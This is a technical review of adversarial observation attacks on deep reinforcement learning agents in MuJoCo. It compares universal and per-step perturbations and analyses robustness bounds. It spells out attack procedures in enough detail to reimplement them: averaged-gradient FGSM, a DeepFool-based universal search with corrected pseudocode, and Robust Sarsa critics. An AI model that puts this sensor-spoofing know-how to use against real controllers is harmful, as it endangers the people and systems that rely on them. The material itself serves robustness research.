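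Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) show in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* how an attacker can be weaker when it can't adapt its perturbation to earlier observations. In their example, a rover measures the grain size and texture of sand before deciding whether to cross it. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular. If the grains are large and angular, a false "smooth" reading sends the rover into the sand when it has read the size correctly, but keeps it out when it has misread the size as small. An adversary that can take the earlier readings into account falsifies the texture only in the first case. One that has to use the same error rate in both cases sometimes keeps the rover out of sand it would otherwise have entered.

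Kraske and colleagues prove the corresponding ordering by the same inclusion argument. They also find that the weaker adversary, whose errors cannot depend on the history, is harder to analyse. Their method needs up to exponential time for this adversary, but only polynomial time when errors can depend on the history. The weaker adversary can still choose different errors in different states, so it has more freedom than a universal perturbation.

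On average, random noise that changes at every step cannot do more damage than the strongest state-dependent attack. But it can do more or less damage than the best universal perturbation, as the example below shows.

### Why experiments can reverse the order

The inequality compares the best possible attacks, while an experiment compares only the attacks that particular algorithms found. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended PPO agent in Walker2d whose natural return was 4620. An attack that looks for false readings with a low V reduced the return only to 4589. Random noise reduced it to 4480, and an attack with a better critic, trained separately on the victim's behaviour, reduced it to 914. All three had the same budget, so the first attack missed perturbations that reduce the return by 80 per cent.

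Learned attackers also fail to find the strongest attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested two of them, SA-RL and PA-AD, on agents trained without a defence, and each fell well short of the strongest attack in at least one task. In Hopper, SA-RL lowered the return to 79, while PA-AD lowered it only to 823. In Walker2d, PA-AD lowered the return to 336 and SA-RL only to 719.

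A universal perturbation has a practical advantage because the attacker can choose among candidate vectors by measuring the agent's actual return under each one, instead of using a surrogate loss. If a universal perturbation outperforms a state-dependent one in an experiment, then according to the theory the cause must be either sampling error or a weak state-dependent attack.

### A bound on the lost value

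Theorem 5 of Zhang, Chen and colleagues limits the loss that even the strongest adversary can cause:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D_TV is the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If no permitted reading changes the action distribution much, no permitted attack can reduce the value much.

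The theorem is of limited use because α is so large. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, γ/(1−γ)² is 9900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward, R_max. But values lie between −100 and 100 times R_max, so no attack could remove more than 200 · R_max. The theorem is therefore informative only if the total variation stays below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, the threshold is half that.

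The threshold is so low because the theorem covers every possible task. A total variation of 0.01 means, roughly, that the perturbed policy acts differently once in 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so it contains one different action on average. In some tasks, a single wrong action ruins everything that follows. The theorem does not account for the fact that a walking robot usually recovers from a slightly wrong torque.

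The proof rests on a result by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which bounds the difference in return between any two policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in one term. Restoring it changes the constant to 2/(1−γ)², or 20,000, which makes no practical difference. The original result is also a little more useful for a universal perturbation, because it averages over states instead of taking the worst one:

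J(π) − J(π_δ) ≤ 2 · R_max/(1−γ)² · E[ D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|s+δ)) ]

Here π_δ is the perturbed policy, J is the expected discounted return, and the average is over states that the unperturbed policy visits. An experimenter could estimate the right-hand side from ordinary recordings, without running the attack, but it would be useful only if it were below about 0.01 in total variation.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, tighten the bound by bringing in the gap V̂ between the victim's best and worst states:

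|J(π) − J(π_ν)| ≤ [ γ/(1−γ) · V̂ + 2/(1−γ) · R_max ] · max D_TV

This version of the bound suggests why falls matter so much. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 4. A walker that earns 4 per step has a value of about 400, and one that is about to end its episode has a value near 0, so V̂ is about 400 and the bound is informative only up to a total variation of about 0.01. If a runner could instead get back to full speed from any state within 20 steps, V̂ would be at most 80. The bound would then stay informative up to about 0.046, which is still a very small change in behaviour.

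### The bound for PPO and DDPG

Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, using D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). For two normal distributions over actions, with means μ and μ̂ and covariances Σ and Σ̂,

D_KL = ½ [ log(|Σ̂|/|Σ|) + tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) + (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ) − n ]

where n is the number of motors. With PPO's usual fixed covariance, this reduces to the formula in the previous section.

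*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates Theorem 5 in this form. At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below about 0.0002. In the previous section's example, moving the torque from 0.2 to 0.5 with σ = 0.3 gave a divergence of 0.5, about 2,500 times that threshold.

For DDPG the problem is worse. Its actions are deterministic, so the total variation is 1 as soon as the action changes at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues get round this by adding normal noise of standard deviation σ to each action. Their Theorem 6 then gives, for small changes,

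D_TV ≈ √(2/π) · d/σ, with d = ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

The derivation omits the factor of ½ in Theorem 5's definition of total variation. With that factor, the coefficient is about 0.40 instead of 0.80. Even with this more generous coefficient, at σ = 0.1 the action may move by only about 0.0025 on a scale from −1 to 1. The guarantee also covers only the noisy version of the policy, not the one that experimenters normally test.

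The bound is therefore practically useless for predicting how far a MuJoCo agent's return will drop. Researchers have mainly used it to justify training methods that penalise changes in the action.

### A one-dimensional example

The bound also ignores how errors build up over time, which is exactly where a fixed perturbation differs from a changing one. The following example is only an illustration. Let x be the distance of some object from its target, and let the controller try to remove a fraction k of the distance it reads at each step:

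x′ = x + u,  u = −k(x + δ)

With a constant offset δ, x settles at −δ, where the reading x + δ is zero and the controller makes no further correction. The object therefore stays δ away from the target. This final error is the same for any k between 0 and 2, the range in which the loop is stable.

What could a changing perturbation achieve with the same budget, |δ| ≤ ε? The table gives the long-run mean of x².

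| Perturbation | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε | ε² | ε² |
| Random sign at each step, ±ε | ε²/3 | 3ε² |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | ε²/9 | ε² |
| Worst possible | ε² | 9ε² |

At k = 0.5, no bounded perturbation does more long-run damage than the constant offset. At k = 1.5, the controller overshoots, and an attacker who alternates between +ε and −ε can make the system swing between 3ε and −3ε. A state-dependent attack that always exaggerates the distance from the target produces the same swing. Even random signs produce three times the mean squared distance from the target that the best constant offset does.

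The effect of a single false reading of size 1 shows why. At k = 0.5, it moves x by −0.5, and the error remaining in later steps is −0.25, −0.125 and so on. These effects all have the same sign, and under a constant offset they add up to −1. At k = 1.5, the effects are −1.5, +0.75, −0.375 and so on. They alternate in sign and mostly cancel, so a constant offset again moves x by −1. An attacker who changes the offset's sign at the right moments can move x by the sum of their absolute values, which is 3. With random signs, the variance of x is the sum of the squared effects, which is 1/3 at k = 0.5 and 3 at k = 1.5.

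### When a constant offset is the worst case

The example generalises to linear systems whose response to a single push never goes negative. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) shows that these systems amplify no bounded disturbance more than a constant one. A constant offset is therefore the worst case when the body corrects errors smoothly, without overshooting. It is weak when the body overshoots or oscillates, because the effects of different steps then partly cancel.

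Control engineers have studied constant sensor errors for years under the name of bias injection attacks. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) calls them less sophisticated than attacks that vary over time. For a linear system with dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu, sensors y = Cx and controller u = Ky, the steady-state formula in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) becomes, for an offset δ on all the sensors,

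x∞ = (I − (A + BKC))⁻¹ B K δ

K appears twice, in the push that the false reading causes and in the correction that follows. In the one-dimensional example the two factors of k cancel, so controllers with k = 0.1 and k = 1 both end up ε from the target, even though the first changes its initial action by only 0.1ε and the second by ε. The immediate change in the action, which Theorem 5 measures, can therefore be a poor guide to a constant offset's effect over a whole episode.

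The stability of the linear loop depends on A + BKC, which does not contain δ, so a constant offset can displace the system but never destabilise it. A neural network, however, responds with different strength in different states. Even a modest displacement could put a robot in a posture where the network's corrections no longer keep it from falling.

Walking probably combines both cases. Noise that changes at every step partly averages out, which favours a constant offset. But a gait is also periodic, so a push that helps the attack at one point in the stride may work against it at another. A state-dependent attacker can time its pushes to the stride, which is impossible with a constant offset.

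Suppose an episode starts at the target and terminates early if |x| exceeds 2ε. At k = 0.5, no perturbation within the budget can trigger termination. At k = 1.5, a constant offset still cannot, but random signs usually will within a few steps.

### Why one vector can work in many states

All this assumes that a fixed δ pushes the actions in much the same way at every step. For a small perturbation, a neural policy is approximately linear around each state:

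π(s + δ) ≈ π(s) + J(s)δ

J(s) is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each action responds to each observation. In Walker2d it has 6 rows and 17 columns. If J(s) were the same in every state, a universal perturbation δ would add the same torques, Jδ, at every step. In practice J(s) varies, but one perturbation can still work if the observations that matter most in one state also matter in most others.

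The pushes also have to be harmful. By an identity that Achiam and colleagues restate, the lost discounted return is exactly the discounted sum, over the states that the perturbed robot visits, of

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(s + δ))

for a deterministic policy. If the policy is not at a maximum of Q, a small push in one direction lowers Q and the opposite push raises it, so the effects in different states can cancel. But DDPG, TD3 and SAC all train the policy to seek high values of Q. Near a maximum, a push in either direction lowers Q, and the loss is approximately

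½ (J(s)δ)ᵀ H(s) (J(s)δ)

where H(s) describes how sharply Q falls away from its peak. This term is never negative, so the losses in different states add up even if the pushes point in different directions. A well-trained policy loses little from each small push, but it also gives a universal perturbation fewer chances to do good by accident.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the linear approximation into an attack on image classifiers. They stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer for 64 images and looked for the single vector that most changed the layer's output across all of them. The best such vectors changed the predicted labels of 44 to 60 per cent of 50,000 images, depending on the network. The same calculation for Walker2d would stack the policy's 6-by-17 Jacobians for all recorded states and find the vector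 that changes the torques most, which need not be the one that reduces return the most.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, give a condition under which a single vector can fool a classifier on most inputs. If the most damaging directions for nearly all inputs lie close to a shared m-dimensional space, and the boundary between labels is locally flat, then a vector of length proportional to √m is enough. Random noise needs a length proportional to √n, where n is the number of input values. Their theorem lets the attacker add the vector to some inputs and subtract it from others, which a universal perturbation does not allow. They also conclude that flat boundaries do not fully explain how vulnerable deep networks are, and that shared directions of curvature matter more.

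A small shared space gives the attacker a very large advantage over noise when the input is an image with tens of thousands of pixels. Walker2d has just 17 readings, so even a single direction shared by every state would give only the roughly fourfold advantage mentioned earlier.

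## Experiments with one fixed perturbation: DDPG and PPO in MuJoCo

Two research groups have added a fixed vector to the joint readings of trained MuJoCo agents and measured the effect on reward. Xiao and colleagues attacked DDPG agents in 2019, and Tekgul and Marchal attacked PPO agents in 2021. Both studies give their MuJoCo returns as graphs instead of tables. Although they are old for this field, they are still the most direct evidence on universal perturbations in these tasks.

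### Gradients from the first k observations

Successive observations in a control task are highly correlated. Xiao and colleagues therefore guessed that a perturbation computed from a few frames would go on working for the rest of the episode, which would save the attacker from computing a new gradient at every step. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker watches the first k observations of an episode without interfering.
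2. The attacker averages the gradients of the loss at these observations and applies FGSM to the average, which gives one vector.
3. The attacker adds that vector to every later observation until the episode ends.

The next episode needs a new vector, so the perturbation is universal only within an episode.

For black-box attacks on images, Xiao and colleagues devised a way to estimate gradients with fewer queries than perturbing every pixel requires. It tests a few random pixels, keeps those where the gradient is large, and then tests their neighbours. In the driving simulator TORCS, this cut the number of queries per image from 14,112 to between about 1,200 and 6,100. The method is of little use in MuJoCo, because adjacent readings in the observation vector are not related the way adjacent pixels are, and there are so few readings that testing them all takes few queries.

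A further refinement keeps only the 20 per cent of the first k frames in which the Q values vary most between actions. The reasoning is that a false observation does little harm in a state where every action is about equally good. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that falsifying a high-variance observation lowers the expected return more than falsifying a low-variance one. But the proof assumes that a larger variance goes with a larger loss from the wrong action, which is most of what it was meant to establish. It also covers only a single falsified observation, not the average of several gradients. The variance formula sums over a finite list of actions, whereas a DDPG agent chooses from a continuous range, so an attacker would have to sample some actions before using the formula on HalfCheetah or Hopper.

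### The DDPG results on HalfCheetah and Hopper

The budgets (ε) for both MuJoCo tasks were 0.005 and 0.01. A footnote gives the range of the values as 0 to 1, which is true of rescaled pixels but not of joint angles and velocities, so the physical size of these perturbations is uncertain, though small on either of two readings. If ε applied to raw readings, 0.01 allowed an error of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) in Hopper's tilt, a twentieth of the tilt at which the episode ends. If ε applied to normalised readings, 0.01 allowed each to be wrong by 1 per cent of its standard deviation, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues later used a budget 7.5 times as large for Hopper.

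As a control, Xiao and colleagues drew one random vector from uniform noise and added it to every observation after the k-th. This control is constant and starts when the attack does, as it should. But uniform noise is smaller on average than an FGSM-type vector with the same ε, so part of any difference in their effects would be due to size rather than direction.

The paper has two sets of graphs for MuJoCo. One compares attacks on the observations, and the other plots cumulative reward under perturbations computed from the selected frames. The accompanying text gives no percentages and no figures for the return with or without the attack. It concludes, for MuJoCo and the Atari games together, that the attack achieves "reasonably good attack performance" for at least one value of k. This is a weak claim, because picking the most damaging of several values of k overstates the attack's effect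 unless the final measurement uses new episodes.

The more specific findings all come from other environments. In TORCS:

- the fixed random vector was not effective
- estimated gradients worked nearly as well as exact ones
- frames with a high variance in Q gave a stronger attack than frames with a low variance
- 10 frames seemed to be too few for an accurate perturbation, while 60 gave reasonably good results

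In the Atari game Pong, 10 frames were enough, and in Enduro, a driving game, 160 worked better than 10 or 60.

The TORCS result for random vectors is the least likely to hold in MuJoCo, because the TORCS agent sees images. A random vector should fall much further short of an attack on thousands of pixels than of an attack on HalfCheetah's 17 readings. Comparing random vectors with the attack is therefore most informative in the MuJoCo tasks, but the text doesn't discuss that comparison for them.

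The best k for a game may also be a poor choice for a walking robot, because MuJoCo robots start from near rest. In Walker2d, where each step lasts 0.008 seconds, the first 60 observations would cover about half a second, while the robot is still speeding up. The attacker would then be fitting the vector to the start of the run but applying it to a steady gait.

### A perturbation computed from one recorded episode

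Tekgul and Marchal object that this attack needs a new vector in every episode, requires the attacker to freeze the task while computing it, and varies in strength with how the episode begins. Their alternative does all the computation before the attack. The attacker has white-box access, including to the critic's weights, but cannot reset the environment or return to an earlier state.

The attacker first records one episode of the victim's normal behaviour. A Walker2d agent that stays upright to the end provides 1000 observations. The attacker also copies the critic's weights into a separate network so that the search for a perturbation does not need the running agent.

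The second step is to discard unimportant states. As in the earlier study, the attacker keeps the states where the estimated values of the actions differ most. This works for Atari, where the actions can be listed. In MuJoCo the actions are continuous and can't be listed, and PPO learns only a state-value function V, not a Q critic. The algorithm for continuous control still takes the reduced set of states as input, but the formula for choosing them can't be applied without changes.

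The third step is the search for the vector. It adapts the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for image classifiers, which counts an image as fooled when its label changes. A robot's observation has no label, so Tekgul and Marchal substitute a drop in the critic's estimate. A state s counts as fooled when

V(s + δ) + α < V(s)

where α is a margin that the attacker chooses. In working order, the search goes as follows:

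1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Go through the recorded states one at a time. If the current δ already fools a state, move on to the next.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra vector Δ that would fool the state when added to δ.
4. Replace δ with δ + Δ, and cut any coordinate that exceeds the budget back to −ε or +ε.
5. After each pass, count the share of recorded states that δ fools. Stop when it reaches 95 per cent, or after a set number of passes.

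Step 3 uses DeepFool, an algorithm for finding the shortest way across a classifier's decision boundary. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats the calculation if the real boundary turns out to be further off. With g for the gradient of V at s + δ, one jump in the present case is

Δ = −[ (V(s + δ) − V(s) + α) / ‖g‖² ] · g

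The bracket contains the amount by which V still has to drop, divided by the squared length of the gradient.

For example, a critic might be exactly linear around two recorded states, with gradient (3, −4) at the first and (5, −1) at the second. Here α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. At the first state, V has to drop by 0.5 and ‖g‖² is 25, so Δ = (−0.06, 0.08). At the second state, this vector lowers V by only 0.38, which is 0.12 short. The next update adds about (−0.023, 0.005), so δ becomes (−0.083, 0.085). This δ lowers V by at least 0.5 at both states, so the search ends.

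The averaged-gradient method would have done more damage by the same measure. Its average gradient is (4, −2.5), which gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1) and lowers V by 0.7 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The DeepFool search stopped earlier because it had reached its margin. This illustrates why Tekgul and Marchal found that their perturbations of Atari images were smaller than those of other attacks with the same ε. In such a search, ε only sets the maximum size of the perturbation, and α determines how much of that maximum the attacker uses. Attacks compared at equal ε may therefore use perturbations of different sizes.

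Tekgul and Marchal also made the attack of Xiao and colleagues universal across episodes. They average the gradients over the first k states of the recorded episode and keep the resulting vector fixed. For Atari, the loss is the negative logarithm of Q, the estimated value of the chosen action. For MuJoCo, they replace Q with V, the estimated value of the state. If the logarithm remains, each state's gradient is divided by V(s), so states with a low value count for more in the average.

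All these vectors are limited because the attacker fits them to states that the robot visits without interference. Once the perturbation starts to work, the robot moves differently and reaches states that the recording does not contain. The attacker could record a second episode under the perturbation and repeat the search, but neither study describes doing so.

### Two misprints in the published algorithm

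The algorithm that Tekgul and Marchal print for continuous control differs from the steps above in two places, and would not work as printed.

The condition in step 2 is reversed. As printed, the algorithm searches for an extra vector only if V(s + δ) + α < V(s), meaning that δ already fools the agent in state s. δ starts at zero, so the condition is initially V(s) + α < V(s), which is false for any positive α. The algorithm would therefore never change δ and would return a vector of zeros.

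The line for step 4 reads

δ ← sign( min( |δ + Δ|, ε ) )

Taking absolute values first removes the direction of every coordinate, and taking the sign last removes the size. Applied to the vector (−0.06, 0.08) from the example, the line gives (1, 1), which is ten times the budget and points the wrong way in the first coordinate. The intended operation is presumably

δ ← sign(δ + Δ) · min( |δ + Δ|, ε )

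which does the same job as the trimming step of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

These are almost certainly typesetting errors, not errors in the experiment. A vector of zeros could not have lowered an agent's return, and Tekgul and Marchal report that their perturbation did. The paper's revision history is further evidence. An earlier version has the same reversed condition in its Atari algorithm. The later version corrects it there but prints the reversed condition in the new algorithm for continuous control. A reimplementation based on the paper would need both corrections.

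### The PPO results on Walker2d and Humanoid

Tekgul and Marchal did not train their own MuJoCo victims. They downloaded PPO agents that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had trained for Walker2d and for Humanoid, a three-dimensional figure with arms and legs, and confirmed that the agents performed about as well as originally reported. They ran five kinds of perturbation with budgets from 0 to 0.2 and averaged the return over 50 episodes:

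- random noise
- FGSM, recomputed at every step
- averaged gradients, computed within each episode
- averaged gradients from the recorded episode
- the DeepFool-based search

Atari agents see four frames at once, and Tekgul and Marchal distinguish a perturbation that differs between the frames from one that is the same for all four. A MuJoCo observation is a single vector, so the two versions are identical.

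In Humanoid, FGSM was the most effective attack. In Walker2d, the universal perturbation from the DeepFool search lowered the return more than FGSM did at budgets of 0.12 and above. From this, Tekgul and Marchal conclude that their findings on universal perturbations in Atari games generalise to continuous control.

The Walker2d result looks odd because, in theory, the best state-dependent attack is always at least as strong as the best universal perturbation. Either FGSM was a weak attack here or the difference is noise.

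The universal perturbation's lead could be due to noise. Suppose the returns under each attack have a standard deviation of 1000 between episodes, about what Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured for an attacked DDPG agent in Walker2d. With 50 episodes per attack, the difference between two mean returns then has a standard error of 200, and a gap of less than about 400 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the universal perturbation was ahead over a range of budgets. But each budget has its own vector, and all of them may come from the same recorded episode. A second recording might have produced a stronger or weaker perturbation.

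The more likely explanation is that FGSM is a weak attack at large budgets, because its single gradient step becomes less accurate as ε grows and the universal perturbation overtook it only there. DeepFool recomputes the gradient after every step, so it handles a curved critic better. The robot's motion may also matter, because FGSM can reverse the sign of a coordinate's perturbation several times within one stride, and some of the resulting errors will cancel. The published comparison cannot separate these explanations. An attack that takes several gradient steps at each observation would test the first one, since it would remove FGSM's disadvantage while still letting the perturbation change between observations.

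Perturbations this large are also harder to call small. If ε applies to normalised readings, as it did when Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested these agents, then a budget of 0.2 lets every reading be wrong by up to a fifth of its standard deviation. With the standard deviations invented earlier for Walker2d, the torso's height could be wrong by two centimetres and the knee's speed by 0.6 radians per second. A budget of 0.2 is four times the one Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for the same task.

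Tekgul and Marchal write that attacks based on V need an ε of at least 0.2, the largest budget they tried, to fool the policies effectively. In the Atari games, 0.01 was enough to ruin nearly every agent, although pixels and joint readings are too different for the ratio between these two numbers to mean much. Still, saying that the Atari findings generalise overstates the evidence. A fixed vector can harm a PPO walker, but the published result shows serious harm only when the sensor errors are considerable.

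The DDPG and PPO results are difficult to reconcile. If Xiao and colleagues did substantial damage to Hopper with a budget of 0.01, they needed a twentieth of the budget that Tekgul and Marchal needed for Walker2d. The studies differ in the training algorithm, the robot, the critic that the attack used and the scale of the readings, and any of these could explain the gap.

Another comparison of ways to compute a universal vector used an image classifier, VGG-16, rather than a robot. Tekgul and Marchal found that the averaged-gradient method changed the labels of at most 30 per cent of the test images, whereas the original DeepFool-based method had changed 78 per cent with the same budget. They infer that their search would also beat averaged gradients against agents in complex environments. That may be right for agents that see varied images. But a walking robot repeats nearly the same stride,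 so its gradients may vary much less than those from a thousand kinds of photograph, and a simple average may work almost as well.

### Computing time

The table gives the times that Tekgul and Marchal measured for the two MuJoCo tasks with ε = 0.02.

| Attack | Walker2d, in advance | Walker2d, during the task | Humanoid, in advance | Humanoid, during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, at every step | none | 0.31 ms | none | 0.35 ms |
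| Averaged gradients, within the episode | none | 20 ms | none | 20 ms |
| Averaged gradients, from a recording | 0.02 s | 0.029 ms | 0.02 s | 0.024 ms |
| DeepFool-based search | 8.75 s | 0.029 ms | 35.86 s | 0.024 ms |

The attacker has about 7.9 milliseconds in both tasks, which is the interval between two observations minus the agent's response time. That is easily enough to apply a stored vector or compute an FGSM perturbation.

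An earlier version of the paper reached a different conclusion about FGSM because it compared the time each attack takes with the agent's response time alone. For Walker2d the response time is only 0.092 milliseconds, so FGSM appeared too slow. The later version uses the interval between observations, which is more sensible because the attacker has to finish before the agent needs its next observation, and the agent's reaction speed after that hardly matters.

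The complaint about freezing the task is also much weaker in MuJoCo. In Pong, according to Tekgul and Marchal, the attacker would miss about 102 states on average while computing the averaged-gradient attack. In Walker2d the calculation takes 20 milliseconds, or two and a half steps, so in an episode of 1000 steps an attacker could wait three steps before starting.

Of the two fully universal attacks, the DeepFool search takes about 440 times as long to prepare as the averaged-gradient attack in Walker2d, and about 1,800 times as long in Humanoid. Half a minute of preparation would not stop an attacker, but in the time one search takes for Walker2d, the attacker could compute averaged-gradient vectors from hundreds of sets of states. The attacker would then have to run test episodes to choose the best vector, for instance on a private copy of the simulator.

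The timings were also measured at a budget at which these attacks did little harm. The time needed to add a vector does not depend on ε, but the length of the search may. With a small budget, there may be no permitted vector that fools the agent in 95 per cent of the states, and the search then runs until it reaches its limit on the number of passes.

### A lower critic value need not mean a worse action

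All the gradient-based attacks on the PPO agents are designed to lower V(s + δ), but a lower value for the perturbed state does not necessarily lead the policy to choose a worse action. This is the main weakness of the study, and Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge it.

The critic estimates the value of the state that the robot seems to be in, but a false reading does harm only through the action it provokes. In Walker2d, a fast walker will usually collect more reward in the near future than a slow one, so the critic will tend to assign higher values to higher forward speeds. An attack on V will then report a speed that is too low. The policy may react by pushing off harder, which barely lowers the return and might even raise it. If the attack instead reports a forward lean that doesn't exist, the policy may lean back to correct it and put a balanced robot off balance. Both false readings lower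 the critic's estimate, but only the second is likely to cause a fall.

To first order, the attack on V follows one gradient while the harm depends on another:

- change in the critic's estimate: ∇V(s) · δ
- change in the value of the action taken: (J(s)ᵀ ∇ₐQ) · δ

J(s) is again the policy's Jacobian, and ∇ₐQ measures how the value in the true state changes with the action. The two gradients can point in different directions. Suppose that for two readings the first gradient is (4, 1) and the second is (−2, 1). With ε = 0.1, the attack on V sets δ = (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers the critic's estimate by 0.5, as intended. But the value of the action taken rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the attack slightly helps the robot. The vector (0.1, −0.1) would have lowered the value of the action by 0.3.

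The stopping rule has the same flaw. The search ends when V has dropped by more than α in 95 per cent of the recorded states, which can happen without any change in the robot's behaviour. The corresponding rule is sound for an image classifier because the attacker's goal is to change the label.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that attacking the critic V of their PPO agent in Walker2d did less damage than random noise, while an attack with a separately trained critic removed most of the return. Tekgul and Marchal took their victim agents from the same collection, so the large budgets they needed may reflect the surrogate loss more than the resistance of PPO agents to universal perturbations.

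The better target, Q(s, π(s + δ)), requires a Q critic. Schott and colleagues use this target to attack a SAC agent in HalfCheetah. Their attack computes a new perturbation at every step, but an attacker could average the same gradients over a recorded episode to get a universal one. PPO has no Q critic, so an attacker would first have to train one on the victim's behaviour. Tekgul and Marchal did not test DDPG, TD3 or SAC agents, which already have a Q critic.

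### The remedy left for later

Tekgul and Marchal suggest that the attacker could copy the policy instead of the critic, and look for the universal vector that maximises the total variation distance between the action distributions with and without the perturbation. They leave this for future work, noting that their algorithms would need modification.

For a PPO agent with a single motor and a fixed standard deviation σ, a perturbation that shifts the mean torque by m produces a total variation distance of

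D_TV = 2Φ(m / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean moves from 0.2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.38 when σ is 0.3 and 0.87 when σ is 0.1. It can never exceed 1. This ceiling could be useful in the search for a universal vector, because once the distance is near 1 in some states, the search gains more by changing the action in others. The KL divergence has no ceiling and grows with the square of the shift, so a handful of very sensitive states can dominate its average.

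Both measures are zero and have no usable gradient at δ = 0, where these searches usually start. An attacker would instead have to start from a small random vector and take many steps, and the one-step formula for averaged gradients would no longer work.

Even then, the total variation remedy would ensure only that the vector affects behaviour, which lowering V does not ensure. The effect might not be harmful.

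### Work since 2021

The paper appeared at the ESORICS security conference in 2022, but no replication on MuJoCo joint readings seems to have followed. The *Publications* web page of Atli, who signed the paper as Tekgul, lists a 2023 follow-up that uses universal masks to fingerprint agents rather than to make robots fall. *CIVA* (2026) describes a universal perturbation trained with a policy-based loss, which is close to the proposed remedy, but for agents that see images.

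*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes universal perturbations as less effective than perturbations made for each observation, but says they require very little computation. This fairly summarizes the Atari results and agrees with the Humanoid result. The Walker2d result at large budgets is the exception, and nobody appears to have checked whether it holds for a second PPO agent, a second recording or a stronger state-dependent attack.

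## Perturbations recomputed at every step, and random noise

In theory, a universal perturbation can do no more damage than the best attack that recomputes δ at every step. To count as adversarial, it should also do clearly more damage than random noise of the same size. Several groups have measured the returns of PPO agents under per-step attacks and under random noise, and found a large gap between the two. These results give upper and lower reference points for judging universal perturbations.

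### Attacks that optimise one step at a time

Three of the main attacks follow the same procedure and differ only in their surrogate loss. At each time step, the attacker starts from the true observation, takes several small gradient steps on the loss, and limits the resulting perturbation to the budget.

The critic attack minimises Q(s, π(s + δ)), the estimated value in the true state s of the action the agent chooses when it observes s + δ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the attack as first published followed the gradient of Q(s + δ, π(s + δ)), which evaluates the action in the perturbed state instead. They found the attack more successful when it used the true state. PPO has no Q critic, so against PPO agents they minimised V(s + δ), which has the weakness described in the previous section.

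The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs no critic. It searches for the perturbation δ that maximises the KL divergence between the victim's action distributions with and without δ. The attacker adds a little random noise to each gradient step, because the search would otherwise never leave δ = 0.

Robust Sarsa gives the attacker a better critic. The attacker records the victim's behaviour as a series of transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′) and trains a new Q network to minimise

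[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first term is the standard loss for learning the value of a frozen policy. The second penalises the critic when its estimate changes sharply after a small change in the action, because its gradient may then reflect a quirk of the network more than a real drop in reward. The attacker then runs the critic attack with the new Q.

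The penalty usually makes the attack stronger. With it, the attack lowered a PPO agent's return to 779 in Hopper and 914 in Walker2d, compared with 2757 and 2225 without it. In Humanoid, the attack was stronger without the penalty, lowering the return to 716 compared with 1036.

### Ordinary PPO agents under five attacks

The table shows the mean returns that Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured over 50 episodes, with the relative drop in brackets. The agents had no training against attacks, and the budgets apply to normalised observations.

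| Perturbation | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3168 | 4620 | 5271 |
| Random noise | 2915 (8.0%) | 4480 (3.0%) | 5648 (−7.2%) |
| Critic attack on V | 1799 (43.2%) | 4589 (0.7%) | 5495 (−4.3%) |
| MAD | 1505 (52.5%) | 4469 (3.3%) | 1140 (78.4%) |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 (75.4%) | 914 (80.2%) | 1036 (80.3%) |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 (76.8%) | 927 (79.9%) | 884 (83.2%) |

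The critic attack barely changed the return in Walker2d, and in Humanoid the return under it was higher than the natural return. MAD severely reduced the return in Humanoid but did little more than noise in Walker2d. The Walker2d agent apparently tolerates large errors in its torques as long as they point in harmless directions, and only an attack using a critic trained for the purpose found the harmful ones.

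The worst-case return could be lower than even the lowest return in each column. The attack using the plain Sarsa critic, which is not among the five in the table, cut the return in Humanoid by 86.4 per cent, to 716. The agent earns 5 per step for staying upright, so a return of 716 means that it typically fell within about 150 steps.

### Attackers that learn from the return

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the surrogate loss with trial and error. Its attack, now known as SA-RL, trains a second neural network to turn the true state into a perturbation. The network's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Because the network learns from whole episodes, it can find false readings that do no immediate harm but lead to a fall half a second later. The attack doesn't need the victim's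 weights, since it treats the victim and the simulator together as a black box.

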